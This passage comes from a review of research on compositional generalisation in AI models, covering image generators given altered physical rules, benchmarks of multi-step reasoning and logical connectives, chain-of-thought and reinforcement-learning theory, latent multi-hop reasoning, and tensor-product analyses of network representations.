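Lei and colleagues therefore ran three further tests on the ten open models. One used simple symbols in place of realistic scenes, with 198 requests based on 33 rules. Some requests followed the real rule and others changed it, for example by making gravity pull to the left. Scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.61 with the real rules and from 0.07 to 0.53 with the altered ones, and the average drop was only 0.05. Most models did badly with both, which points to an inability to apply rules. If a strong prior were the main problem,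 they should have done well with the real rules.

Another test used 113 pairs of things that rarely appear together, each matched with a common pair. Models scored 0.92 to 0.99 on the common pairs and 0.80 to 0.90 on the rare ones. They could clearly combine the parts, though unfamiliarity lowered their scores by about 0.12 on average. This agrees with the finding that some vision models trained from scratch can draw new pairs of colours and shapes, and it suggests that rarity alone doesn't explain the near-total failure on reversed relations. For a rare pair, the model only has to show the two things together in the right way, whereas a reversed relation has a familiar version that uses exactly the same words.

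In the last test, the researchers took altered requests that stated the outcome and replaced the names of key objects or attributes with descriptions. A request might mention "a curved fruit with a thick peel" instead of "a banana", because the word "banana" may itself make a yellow fruit more likely. All ten models improved, by 0.01 to 0.09 and by about 0.04 on average. This is consistent with a learned prior attached to particular nouns, but the effect is small, and the descriptions may also have helped just by giving more detail.

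Lei and colleagues conclude that following altered rules is harder than combining visual parts. The tests support this for the open models, but the tests used different requests and scoring, so the sizes of the drops aren't strictly comparable. BAGEL's scores also suggest that part of the problem is interpreting the request, because the version that reasons before it draws did better on all three types of request, including those that stated the outcome.

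### A dog first, then a wolf

If a model's prior overrides the prompt by default, preventing this should make it possible to get the right picture from the same model. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues did this in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (2025), using models that form a picture gradually.

These are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps (50 in this study). The early steps set the layout and the later ones fill in detail. When FLUX, one such model, is prompted for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday, the early steps produce a night sky with a moon, which the later steps can't undo.

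A howling wolf conflicts with midday only because pictures of howling wolves usually show the night. Huberman and colleagues call this a contextual contradiction. In another example, the prompt describes a woman writing with a dart, but the model draws a pen. The researchers measured how strongly each word influenced each part of the picture, and found that "writing" influenced the area around the woman's hand more than "dart" did.

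Their solution is to begin with a different description. For the first steps, the model receives a request for a dog and a bird at midday, which contains no conflict. It then receives the original request, and the dog and bird become a wolf and a bat in daylight. The method depends on a good substitute. When the researchers started with a rat instead of a bird, nothing in the layout was flying, and the result was a sitting wolf with bat wings.

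GPT-4o, a language model, chose the substitutes and when to switch, and also scored how well the pictures matched the requests. The table shows these scores on a scale from 20 to 100.

| | 500 odd requests | 100 of the hardest | 40 contradictory requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 78.9 | 44.3 | 57.2 |
| FLUX with substitutes | 85.1 | 62.1 | 66.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.6 | 55.7 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with substitutes | 85.9 | 64.4 | 65.3 |

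The human results are more convincing because GPT-4o might be biased towards pictures it had helped to plan. In a study, 61 people judged the version with substitutes a better match for the request in 81% of comparisons with plain FLUX and 70% of those with Stable Diffusion 3.

The image models had no extra training, so they must already have been able to draw many of these scenes, and their failures were therefore due partly to habit. Habit does not fully explain the remaining failures. Huberman and colleagues attributed 63% of them to a badly chosen substitute, which they could often fix by choosing a better one by hand. Another third were due to the image model itself, which could not, for example, draw an empty swimming pool even with suitable descriptions.

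The method also relies on the language model for common sense, since that model has to recognise that wolves suggest night and that a dog is roughly the right shape but doesn't have the same associations. The order of the words hardly matters for the wolf and the bat, so success there doesn't show that an image model can distinguish who is riding whom.

### How the newest models do

The closed models in CF-World are the newest generators in any of these studies, and they did much better than the open ones on altered laws. When the request included the outcome, the four closed models scored 0.63 to 0.67 and the ten open models scored 0.29 to 0.44. When it didn't, the closed models scored 0.50 to 0.59 and the open models 0.16 to 0.30. The closed models still lost more than a quarter of their score when the law changed.

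Gemini 3 Pro gave most of the closed models higher scores on the altered requests than Qwen3-VL did, up to 0.76 with the outcome stated and 0.67 without. Google makes both Gemini and Nano Banana Pro, the best model in the comparison, so some bias is possible. But Gemini's scores exceeded Qwen3-VL's by about as much for the OpenAI and ByteDance models, and Qwen3-VL also ranked Nano Banana Pro first. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, both judges agreed fairly well with two human raters, though less well on the altered requests than overall.

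Lei and colleagues suggest that the closed models lead because of better training data and design. The advantage of BAGEL with reasoning suggests that some closed models may also do better because they work out what a request means before they draw. These findings don't cover generators released later in 2026, which may be better still.

The researchers didn't run the symbol, rare-pair and rewording tests on the closed models, so it isn't clear whether these models' remaining errors come from inability or habit. Asking for a black dog chasing a white dog, and then for the reverse, would help to show which. Neither arrangement is more common, so a model that often confused the two would have trouble combining the parts, whatever its habits.

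## Combining several reasoning steps

Many everyday questions need two or more reasoning steps, each using the result of the one before, whereas a picture of one dog chasing another needs only a single combination. A model can be good at every step and still get the whole question wrong, so researchers test the steps both separately and together.

### Tools in the garage

Suppose a garage contains 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers, and everything electrical has to go into a weatherproof cabinet. Working out how many items go in takes two steps. The first is to use common sense to recognise that the drill, the cords and the leaf blower are electrical. The second is to add them up: 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.

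Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, tested language models on 180 questions of this type. They also wrote two easier versions of each one. For the garage, the common-sense version asks only which items go into the cabinet, and the arithmetic version names those items and asks how many there are. The *composition gap*, a measure that Press and colleagues introduced in 2023, is then

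gap = share of questions with both steps right − share with the combined question right.

Comparing the combined score with the score on either step alone would be unfair, because mistakes on separate steps add up. A model that gets 90% right on each step, with unrelated mistakes, gets both steps right on only 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9). If it also scored 81% on the combined questions, it would have no trouble combining the steps.

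The table shows the results for people without special expertise and for four of the models, in percent.

| | Common sense | Arithmetic | Both steps | Combined question | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84.4 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 82.8 | −3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.9 | 96.1 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 16.7 |
| SimpleRL 32B | 95.6 | 97.8 | 93.9 | 66.7 | 27.2 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning 14.7B | 95.6 | 95.0 | 91.7 | 62.2 | 29.5 |
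| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 | 83.9 | 68.3 | 33.3 | 35.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B was better than people at each step but worse at the combined questions. People's negative gap could easily be due to chance, and probably doesn't mean that combining steps helped them. The difference was seven questions out of 180, only one person answered each version of a question, and different people answered the three versions.

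All 61 open models in the study had a gap. The median model got both separate steps right for nearly 75% of questions but answered only 42% of the combined questions correctly. Models with extra training in reasoning had gaps as large as those of the other models.

In one question, a fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. A user has jogged alone every day for a week, played two football matches and four games of basketball, and run one marathon. The user has earned three medals, two for football and one for the marathon. When Llama 3.3 70B only had to name the events that qualified, it ruled out basketball because a game has about ten players. In the combined question, it reasoned that a basketball session might include several matches, counted all four games and answered seven.

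### What the gap measures

The models had almost no gap on two older tests that each combine steps of a single type. On MultiArith, where both steps are arithmetic, the average gap was below one point. On Bamboogle, where both steps are recalling facts, models got both steps right 53% of the time and the combined question right 52% of the time. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the models' difficulty comes from mixing two types of reasoning.

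Another possibility is that the models don't notice the common-sense step. The combined question about the garage doesn't mention sorting the tools into electrical and non-electrical ones, whereas the common-sense version asks for this and the arithmetic version gives the result. MultiArith questions, by contrast, include every quantity needed to answer them. People also had more help, because their instructions explained that some questions need a common-sense step before the arithmetic, while the models had only the two worked examples that people also saw.

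Irrelevant numbers explain part of the gap for small models. When the researchers added the quantities to the common-sense questions, Llama 3.3 70B lost only about two points, but Llama 3.1 8B lost 18, about half the size of its gap.

The researchers also looked inside two small models for the units that contributed most to the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the units for the combined version of a question overlapped by 39% with those for the arithmetic version but by only 3% with those for the common-sense version. The researchers take this as a sign that the model fails to use its common-sense units. But the combined and arithmetic versions have nearly the same wording and the same answer, a number, while the answer to the common-sense version is a list of objects, so a model that combined the steps perfectly might show much the same pattern.

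Another 30 questions required doing arithmetic first and then using common sense to judge the result. In one, Marika wants to spend the rest of her life travelling, and could visit either 75 countries for two years each or 195 countries for three months each. The first plan takes 150 years and the second about 49, so only the second is possible. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76.7% on the arithmetic and 70.0% on the common sense, but 36.7% on the combined questions. If its mistakes on the two steps had been unrelated, it would have scored about 54%.

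### Joining answers with "and", "or" and "neither"

A question can also combine two judgements of plausibility. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (Junias and Pacheco, 2026) contains multiple-choice questions in which each answer is a pair of statements. If Sammy wants to go where the people are, for example, "local events and social venues" is a good answer because both places suit him. "Local events or empty parks" is acceptable because at least one does, and "neither quiet retreats nor empty parks" is right because both are unsuitable.

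The scores in the table are out of 100 and are close to the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would score about 25. In the last column, the choices for a single question use different joining words.

| | And | Or | Neither/nor | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9 | 70.9 | 13.4 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.5 | 70.1 | 39.6 | 61.8 |
| Flan-T5 base, trained on the task | 92.8 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 89.6 |

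Llama 3.3 70B did much worse than guessing on "neither/nor", so it was probably making the same mistake repeatedly. A model that ignored "neither" and chose the most plausible places would reject the right answer nearly every time. Showing Llama three solved examples didn't help.

The test makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. When the researchers had people check the statements, the official answers to the "neither/nor" questions were right only 73.6% of the time, so even a perfect reader would lose points. People answered 7 of 10 such questions correctly, though ten questions are too few for a reliable figure. A "neither/nor" statement is also an odd answer to a question about where someone might go.

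Flan-T5, a much smaller model, learned to handle all the joining words from about 12,000 training examples. Its score on "neither/nor" was higher than the accuracy of the official answers, so it may also have learned some habits of GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the statements. Even so, the larger models' low scores don't seem to come from a basic inability to process "neither".

### Writing down the steps

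A model that writes out its reasoning can read the result of one step before it starts the next. This is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied why it lets models solve longer tasks than those in their training. They proved that

error on the whole task ≤ c × (error on step 1 + error on step 2 + … + error on the last step),

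where c depends on how much text each step contains but not on the number of steps. If "error" simply means the chance of a mistake, c is 1. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps would then fail at most 9% of nine-step tasks, even if it had never seen a task with nine steps.

They tested this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and five operations on rows of symbols, such as reversing a row or rotating it. Each task listed the operations in order. The table shows percentage accuracy on tasks of different lengths. All the training sets contained about 5,000 steps in total.

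| Length of training tasks | Wrote out steps? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | yes | 91.8 | 63.1 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| 3 steps | yes | 99.3 | 95.7 | 88.9 | 79.3 |
| 3 or 5 steps | yes | 100.0 | 97.9 | 94.0 | 90.4 |
| 3 or 5 steps | no | 51.0 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 5.7 |

Written steps made a large difference, but training on single steps was not enough for reliable accuracy on long tasks. In the first row, if every step had stayed as reliable as in the three-step tasks, accuracy on nine steps would have been about 77% (0.918 × 0.918 × 0.918). It was 22%, so the steps must have become less reliable in longer tasks. This is consistent with the proof, which assumes that the steps in training resemble those in the full task. A step in the middle of a long task, with many operations still to do, may look quite different from a step on its own.

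The model could use an operation in long tasks even if it had only practised that operation by itself, as long as it had practised other operations in sequences. Its accuracy on nine-step tasks was between 67% and 87%, depending on the operation. The recurrent networks of 2018 failed almost completely on a similar test in SCAN, where "jump" appeared only by itself in training.

Accuracy also depended on what the model wrote at each step. In the main experiments, each step recorded the current row of symbols and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed some of this information, average accuracy on seven-step tasks fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

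The models in *AgentCoMa* also wrote out their reasoning, and still had an average gap of 29 points. Prompting them to ask and answer their own follow-up questions reduced the gap only to 27. The difference may be that the symbol tasks list every operation, whereas the garage question leaves one out. Written steps help a model carry out a plan, but they can't help with a step that the model has left out of the plan.

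### Training on parts and on whole tasks

Fu and Liu found that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, improved accuracy on SCAN by only a few points. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding single steps with rewarding whole tasks.

In one task, a model has to edit a list. Starting from 1, 2, 3, it might have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1. Positions start at zero, so the list becomes 1, 2, 4, 3, then 2, 4, 3, and finally 2, 5, 4, 3. One copy of the model trained on single changes and another on whole sequences, both for the same number of training rounds.

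Training on single changes made the model better at those changes but hardly improved its performance on sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The difference between the two kinds of training was larger when a sequence mixed insertions with deletions than when it repeated one operation. It was largest on tasks where the model had to work out several results separately and then merge them. On these tasks, the model trained on single steps was nearly perfect at those steps, but its accuracy on whole tasks quickly fell to almost zero as the tasks got longer.

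He and colleagues explain this with a formula much like the one for written steps:

chance of failing the whole task ≤ C × error rate on single steps.

C measures how well the training steps cover the situations that arise in whole tasks. For each situation, the average number of times it arises in a whole task is divided by its share of the single-step training data, and C is the highest result. Suppose half of all whole tasks include a situation once, but it makes up only 0.1% of the single-step examples. C is then at least 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. A model that always failed in that situation, and nowhere else, would be right on 99.9% of the single-step examples but fail half of the whole tasks.

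Transfer in the other direction is easier because a model that completes whole tasks must usually get the first step right. The same pattern appeared in a small trial where models had to call software functions, either one at a time or several for one request. But training on sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a new skill, such as turning a story about clinic appointments into a sorting problem.

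### Programs that divide up a task

Developers can also change a long task so that the model never has to handle it directly. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that surround a language model and control what it receives. An ordinary harness adds every action and result to a record, which the model has to read in full before each new action. After many actions, the record may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

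Zhang and colleagues prefer a harness called a Recursive Language Model, which stores the long text outside the model. To count the complaints among 10,000 customer messages, for example, the model writes a short program that cuts the messages into batches, sends each batch to a fresh copy of the model for labelling, and adds up the results. Each copy receives a short, familiar problem, however long the full list is. The researchers call such problems "locally in-distribution".

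They trained the system on short tasks and tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times longer. In the most extreme case, training texts had up to 64,000 tokens and test texts had up to 4 million. As training went on, the harness's scores on the long tasks rose closely in line with its scores on the short ones. The model without a harness often learned the short tasks faster, but improved much less on the long ones.

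Simpler harnesses that could run code but not call other copies of the model did well on problems that code alone could solve, such as following links in a large network. They did worse when the task required judging the meaning of each piece, as with the complaints. The Recursive Language Model can handle both kinds of problem, since the program applies the same rule to any number of pieces while the model uses its knowledge to judge each one. This is close to what Fodor and Pylyshyn said a successful network would have to do, except that here the network writes the symbolic system instead of containing it.

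Some strategies also carried over to new subjects. After learning to find texts with a similar writing style, the system was better at finding similar mathematics problems.

This approach suits tasks that divide into independent pieces. If the model mislabels a few messages, the count of complaints is only slightly wrong, whereas an early mistake in a chain of reasoning can make every later step wrong. The approach would probably help less with the garage question, which is already short and is difficult because the model has to realise that the tools need sorting.

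### Combining facts without writing anything down

Models can do some multi-step reasoning before they produce the first word of an answer. Researchers test this with questions such as "Which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died?" The model has to recall that he died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. Each fact it has to recall is called a hop.

A model's ability to combine reasoning steps is easy to overestimate, because it can sometimes guess the answer without combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could guess the correct answer, the United States, because the actor and the country often appear together in text. They excluded questions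 whose starting subject and answer might have appeared together in training. On the remaining questions, the best results were about 80% when the linking fact was a country but only about 5% when it was a year.

Training on the separate facts may not be enough for models to combine them either. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models could not combine two invented facts they had learned in later training, but could sometimes combine one invented fact with one they already knew. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) gives evidence that models often retrieve the linking fact correctly but don't use it in later stages of processing.

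Newer models do much better. The table shows results from Greenblatt (2026), *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, for questions about awards, elements and US states.

| | 2 hops (%) | 3 hops (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60 | 34 |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini and Claude scores come from prompts that also contained the numbers from 1 to 300, which carry no information but allow the model more processing before it answers. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its reasoning can't be switched off completely, so there is a small chance that it sometimes used hidden reasoning.

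GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, can combine more steps. In an informal study, Subramani compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 new questions, with reasoning switched off. One group of questions started from the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after and asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Longer versions replaced "Belgrade" with a description, such as the capital farthest downstream on the Danube, and then replaced "the Danube" with another description.

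| Question starts from | Astra (%) | Sol (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| the city of Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| the city where Einstein was born | 20 | 0 |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops, and Sol's at two or three. He suspects the improvement comes from Astra's looped design, which passes information through the same layers more than once, giving the model several chances to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes it to the model being more intelligent. In the table, accuracy still falls as the chain grows, although anyone who knew the facts could answer the longest version in a couple of minutes.

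Small models remain far behind. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports on models with 8 billion adjustable connections, trained on a trillion tokens. The prompt listed the birth years of three people. For three more people, it gave no year, only the name of someone on the list who shared their birth year. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably did better than the 33.3% expected from guessing.

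### Research mathematics and small failures

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues broke problems down into graphs of smaller calculations and found that Transformers could do worse as the graphs became more complex. The paper became a standard reference for the view that language models are bad at combining steps. That view is hard to maintain as a general claim about the systems of 2026, whose research proofs may contain hundreds of interdependent steps.

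METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says in its note *Q* (2026) that AI is probably speeding up mathematics as a whole. The number of new papers posted online has doubled in some areas in less than a year, though the value of AI's contribution is hard to measure. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that an internal version of Astra solved the ten problems before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI estimated that finding the solutions cost about $2,000 at the prices it charged for Sol.

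These successes don't show how often AI systems fail on such problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI's researchers also tried their model on problems it couldn't solve. First Proof is a more controlled test, in which mathematicians set ten research problems and graded the answers. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that in 2026, seven of the ten problems had a passing answer from at least one of four AI systems.

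Part of the contrast with *AgentCoMa* comes from comparing different systems. Its main results are for open models with at most 141 billion parameters, not the leading models of late 2026, which may have a much smaller gap. The multi-hop tests do include a leading model, but they don't let it write out its reasoning, while systems that work on proofs can reason at great length.

Mathematics also allows many attempts. A system that finds a correct proof in 5% of tries has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 100 tries (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). This helps only if someone can identify the correct attempt, which a computer can often do in mathematics. After solving its ten open problems, Astra also translated the arguments into a formal language that a program can check, as Zvi describes. No such program can check whether a model should have counted the basketball games. A mathematical problem also usually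 states its assumptions, whereas the reader has to supply one in the garage question.

A model can also excel at a task in a familiar form but do very poorly when the form is unfamiliar. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The models were also tested in five rare programming languages, which have between 340 and 60,000 times fewer public projects than Python, and the highest score in any of these was 11.2%.

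Another reason, besides rarity, is that these languages are deliberately awkward. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Most human programmers would struggle with them too, though the study didn't test any. The models had the full documentation for each language, and in some trials they could run their programs and correct them up to five times. These corrections helped a little in Brainfuck and Befunge-98, but even with them no model solved any problems in Whitespace.

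## What networks represent internally

A model that correctly reports who chased whom must hold that information in its internal state, a long list of numbers called a vector. It might have a separate code for every combination it has encountered, or build each code from reusable parts. Researchers can't tell which from test scores alone, so they have examined the vectors.

### The binding problem

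Suppose a network gives each word a vector and represents a sentence by adding the vectors. Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and ignore "chase", which adds the same amount either way. "Cats chase dogs" is then (1, 2) + (3, 1) = (4, 3), and "dogs chase cats" is (3, 1) + (1, 2) = (4, 3). The total shows which animals are in the sentence but not which one is chasing the other. Matching each part to its role is what cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

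Separate vectors for "cats as chaser" and "cats as chased" would avoid the problem, but the two vectors would be unrelated. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised the same objection to an earlier proposal.

In Smolensky's tensor product representation, the network multiplies every number in the vector for a word (the filler) by every number in the vector for its position (the role). Let the chaser role be (1, 1) and the chased role be (1, −1):

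- cats as chaser: (1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)
- dogs as chased: (3 × 1, 3 × −1, 1 × 1, 1 × −1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Adding these gives (4, −2, 3, 1) for "cats chase dogs". The same steps give (4, 2, 3, −1) for "dogs chase cats", so the two sentences now have different codes.

The network can also recover the words from the code. To find the chaser in (4, −2, 3, 1), it multiplies each half of the code by the chaser role and adds: 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2, and 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4. The role vector multiplied by itself gives 2, so the network divides both results by 2 and gets (1, 2), which is "cats". The same steps with the chased role give 6 and 2, and dividing by 2 gives (3, 1), which is "dogs".

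### Replacing a network's codes with a formula

Smolensky's scheme showed that a network could be designed to work like this. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, asked whether ordinary networks learn similar codes through training.

Their method, DISCOVER, fits a formula to a network's vectors:

code = W × (filler 1 ⊗ role 1 + filler 2 ⊗ role 2 + …) + b

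Here ⊗ is the multiplication used above, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's own layout. The researchers choose the fillers and roles, and a fitting procedure finds the numbers. They then replace the network's vectors with the formula's and run the rest of the network. If the output is still right, the formula has captured what the rest of the network needs.

The formula is strict, and a network's vectors need not satisfy it. If roles are positions counted from the left, the code for the list Q M Z, minus the code for Q S, plus the code for V S, must equal the code for V M Z. The same calculation gave the missing café price.

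The first test used networks that reverse short lists of letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. One half of each network turns the list into a single vector, and the other half writes the answer from that vector. One formula for computing the vector gives each letter a role that combines its position from the left with its position from the right. When this formula replaced the first half, ten separately trained networks were still right at least 99.98% of the time. Formulas that used only the position from the left, or gave every letter the same role, did badly.

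The result held for four kinds of network and three tasks: copying, reversing and interleaving. The lowest average accuracy was 97.3%, and the rest were above 99%. A formula with 729 roles, based on neighbouring letters, did worse than the one with 21, so the success doesn't come just from having more numbers to adjust. But the original order doesn't matter when sorting letters alphabetically, and a formula with no positions was a fairly good match for networks that learned that task.

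### Seven language models

McCoy and colleagues next studied seven open language models, from GPT-2 XL (2019) to models released in 2025. Like Lepori and colleagues, they focused on the vector for the full stop, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that vector alone. This network was always right for sentences like "The spy helped the poet". For complicated sentences, its accuracy was usually above 50%, even though a single wrong word counted as failure.

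The formula's vectors worked as well as the real ones for the simple sentences and often better for the complicated ones. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, the separate network reconstructed 71% of complicated sentences from the real vectors and 96% from the formula's. The researchers interpret the model's codes as a noisy version of a tensor product and the formula as a clean one. That is reasonable, but the formula also has the advantage of starting from the correct words and positions, so it can restore information that the model's own vector has partly lost.

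These results show what a specially trained reader can extract, which may not be what the language model uses. The researchers therefore ran a more demanding test on GPT-OSS, covering arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting sentences. They left the instructions and worked examples unchanged but replaced the question's vectors in all 25 layers with the formula's vectors, so GPT-OSS had to answer from those. The largest drop in accuracy was about 2.4 percentage points, in arithmetic.

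The researchers chose the roles in this formula, such as "adjective describing the object", using their knowledge of each task. In the most successful version, each word's vector also contained every earlier word. Such a formula is very flexible, with 3,771 roles for the Python task, so a close match is weaker evidence here than in the small networks.

### Moving an adjective inside a model

If a code is a sum of parts, researchers should be able to subtract one part and add another. They tried this on GPT-OSS's code for the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists", subtracting the part for "polite" describing the object and adding the part for "polite" describing the subject. The model then usually answered as if it had been given "The polite economists stopped the tourists".

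| Edit to GPT-OSS's vectors | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| change a number in a sum | 97.8 |
| swap two numbers | 97.8 |
| move a letter between two Python lists | 95.0 |
| move an adjective | 98.0 |
| move a phrase such as "near the actor" | 89.2 |
| average of all 31 kinds of edit | 90.3 |

When the researchers edited only a word's own vector, they could usually change the word but were much less successful at moving it. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over the vectors of several words.

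An edit might also succeed by changing only the word's position in the sentence. To test this, the researchers used pairs of sentences in which an adjective moves from fifth place to eighth, but its grammatical role changes differently in each. In "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian", "popular" moves from the tutor to the librarian, who is the object. In "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian", it makes the same move, but the tutor is the object. If only word order mattered, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other. This worked at most 7% of the time in sentences like these, but up to 61% of the time in some sentences with "who" clauses, where word order evidently still plays a part.

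The edits are the study's best evidence that GPT-OSS uses these codes. They don't test how the codes interact with knowledge of the world, because the researchers chose people and verbs that make sense either way round, such as a spy helping a poet. "The postman bit the dog" would be a harder case, because a learned prior might distort the code for who did the biting. Lepori and colleagues found internal directions for the plausibility of events, but neither study examined whether plausibility affects the codes for who did what.

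### Pairs missing from the formula's training

A formula can match a network's vectors even if the network has no reusable parts. With enough roles and fillers, the formula can in effect memorise an unrelated code for every pair, such as "C in third place". McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain pairs, then tested it on examples that contained them. The formula can predict the code for "C in third place" only if the network builds that code in the same way as the codes for other letters and places.

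The baseline was a guesser generously assumed to know where everything goes except the letters in unfamiliar places. If a list has three such letters, the guesser can arrange them in six ways and will be right a sixth of the time. With four, the guesser will be right 1 time in 24. The formula beat this baseline for nearly every network, often by a wide margin. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and one of the small Transformers, which interleaved letters.

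A check on two purpose-built networks supports the reasoning. The formula extended to new pairs in a network built from tensor products, and failed completely in one that had an arbitrary vector for each pair. But the test also needs a penalty for using more numbers in the formula than necessary. In three of the language models, accuracy on examples with five unfamiliar pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it. The formula probably memorises pairs when it has enough numbers to do so, but the difference shows that the result depends on the fitting method.

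The networks had trained on all the pairs. Only the formula was tested on new ones, so this experiment does not show that a network can handle a new combination.

### Good codes and poor generalisation

McCoy and colleagues point out that their own results are puzzling, because a network with reusable parts should handle new combinations easily, yet the networks in COGS often failed when a word such as "hedgehog" moved from subject to object.

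They suggest that a network may develop orderly codes only for the combinations it meets in training. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older program that learns one vector per word. In a well-known example, subtracting its vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". But word2vec is a lookup table, so if "queen" had never appeared in training, its vector would never have moved to the right place, however orderly the others were.

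This explains how the two findings could both be true, but it fits word2vec better than the networks in question. A Transformer computes the code for a sentence from its words, so it produces some code for "hedgehog" as an object even if "hedgehog" was never an object in its training data. That code might be wrong, or it might be right but processed incorrectly by later layers. In SCAN, one network's vector for "jump" was unlike its vectors for the other actions, which is some evidence that the code itself is wrong.

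Researchers could test whether the fault lies in producing the code or in using it by withholding a pair from the network's own training, then replacing the network's code for that pair with the one the formula predicts. If the network then answered correctly, the fault would lie in producing the code; otherwise, it would lie in using it. The study withheld pairs only from the formula, so it doesn't settle the question.

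### Predicting failures from angles

A network may also fail because its representations of the parts interfere with each other. It usually has to store more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. Suppose "jump" has the direction (1, 0) and "twice" has (0.6, 0.8). A later layer that checks for "jump" by taking the dot product with (1, 0) gets 1 from "jump", but also 0.6 from "twice", which would add nothing if its direction were (0, 1).

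A perfect reader could correct for the overlap. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Concept Search* that real networks read imperfectly, so overlap can predict which combinations will fail. For two directions, their measure of interference is half the cosine of the angle between them, ignoring its sign, which gives 0.3 in the example. For more than two, they add up each direction's cosines with all the others, take the largest total and divide it by the number of directions.

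They tested this on small Transformers trained on SCAN and on Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters. They asked Llama two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and used only those where it could do each step separately. They then measured the angle between its vectors for the two steps. The last column of the table shows roughly what share of the cases with the most interference were failures, averaged over different cut-offs. Ranking the cases at random would give a score equal to the overall failure rate.

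| | Overall failure rate (%) | Ranked by interference (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, vectors of 12 numbers, 4% of commands in training | 29.7 | 45.9 |
| SCAN, vectors of 64 numbers, 4% of commands in training | 20.9 | 31.9 |
| SCAN, vectors of 64 numbers, 8% of commands in training | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.2, two-step questions | 78.4 | 87.3 |

Interference also helped predict which facts Llama would fail to recall in each of ten non-English languages. On SCAN, it was usually a better predictor than how often the words occurred, separately or together, in training.

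Interference accounted for only about 4% of the variation in whether Llama got a two-step question right, and at most 8% on SCAN. Before measuring angles, Lu and colleagues also had to subtract the average vector for each group of similar questions. Without this step, more interference went with *fewer* failures on the two-step questions, although the expected pattern still appeared within each group. They found the groups by inspecting plots, and used a tenth of the combined questions to choose which layer to measure. A developer who wanted to predict failures would therefore still need to test some combinations.

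It is also unclear whether overlap causes the failures. The researchers didn't change any angles to see whether the failures changed. In one experiment, they trained 75 networks on identical data from different random starting points. Each network's own angles predicted its failures only slightly better than the other networks' angles did, with an average rank of 42 out of 75, where chance would give 38. Most of what the angles predict is therefore common to networks with the same training data, and some combinations may just be harder to learn from those data.

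### Perfect scores with unexpected features

High scores don't guarantee that a network has learned reusable parts. In *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (2025, revised 2026), Dimitriadis and Samothrakis trained small networks to move or turn a coloured shape on a black background. In one task the shape moved left or up, and in the other it turned by 90 or 180 degrees. Each task had eight combinations of shape, colour and action. Four appeared in training, and one of the others differed from every training combination in at least two of those three features.

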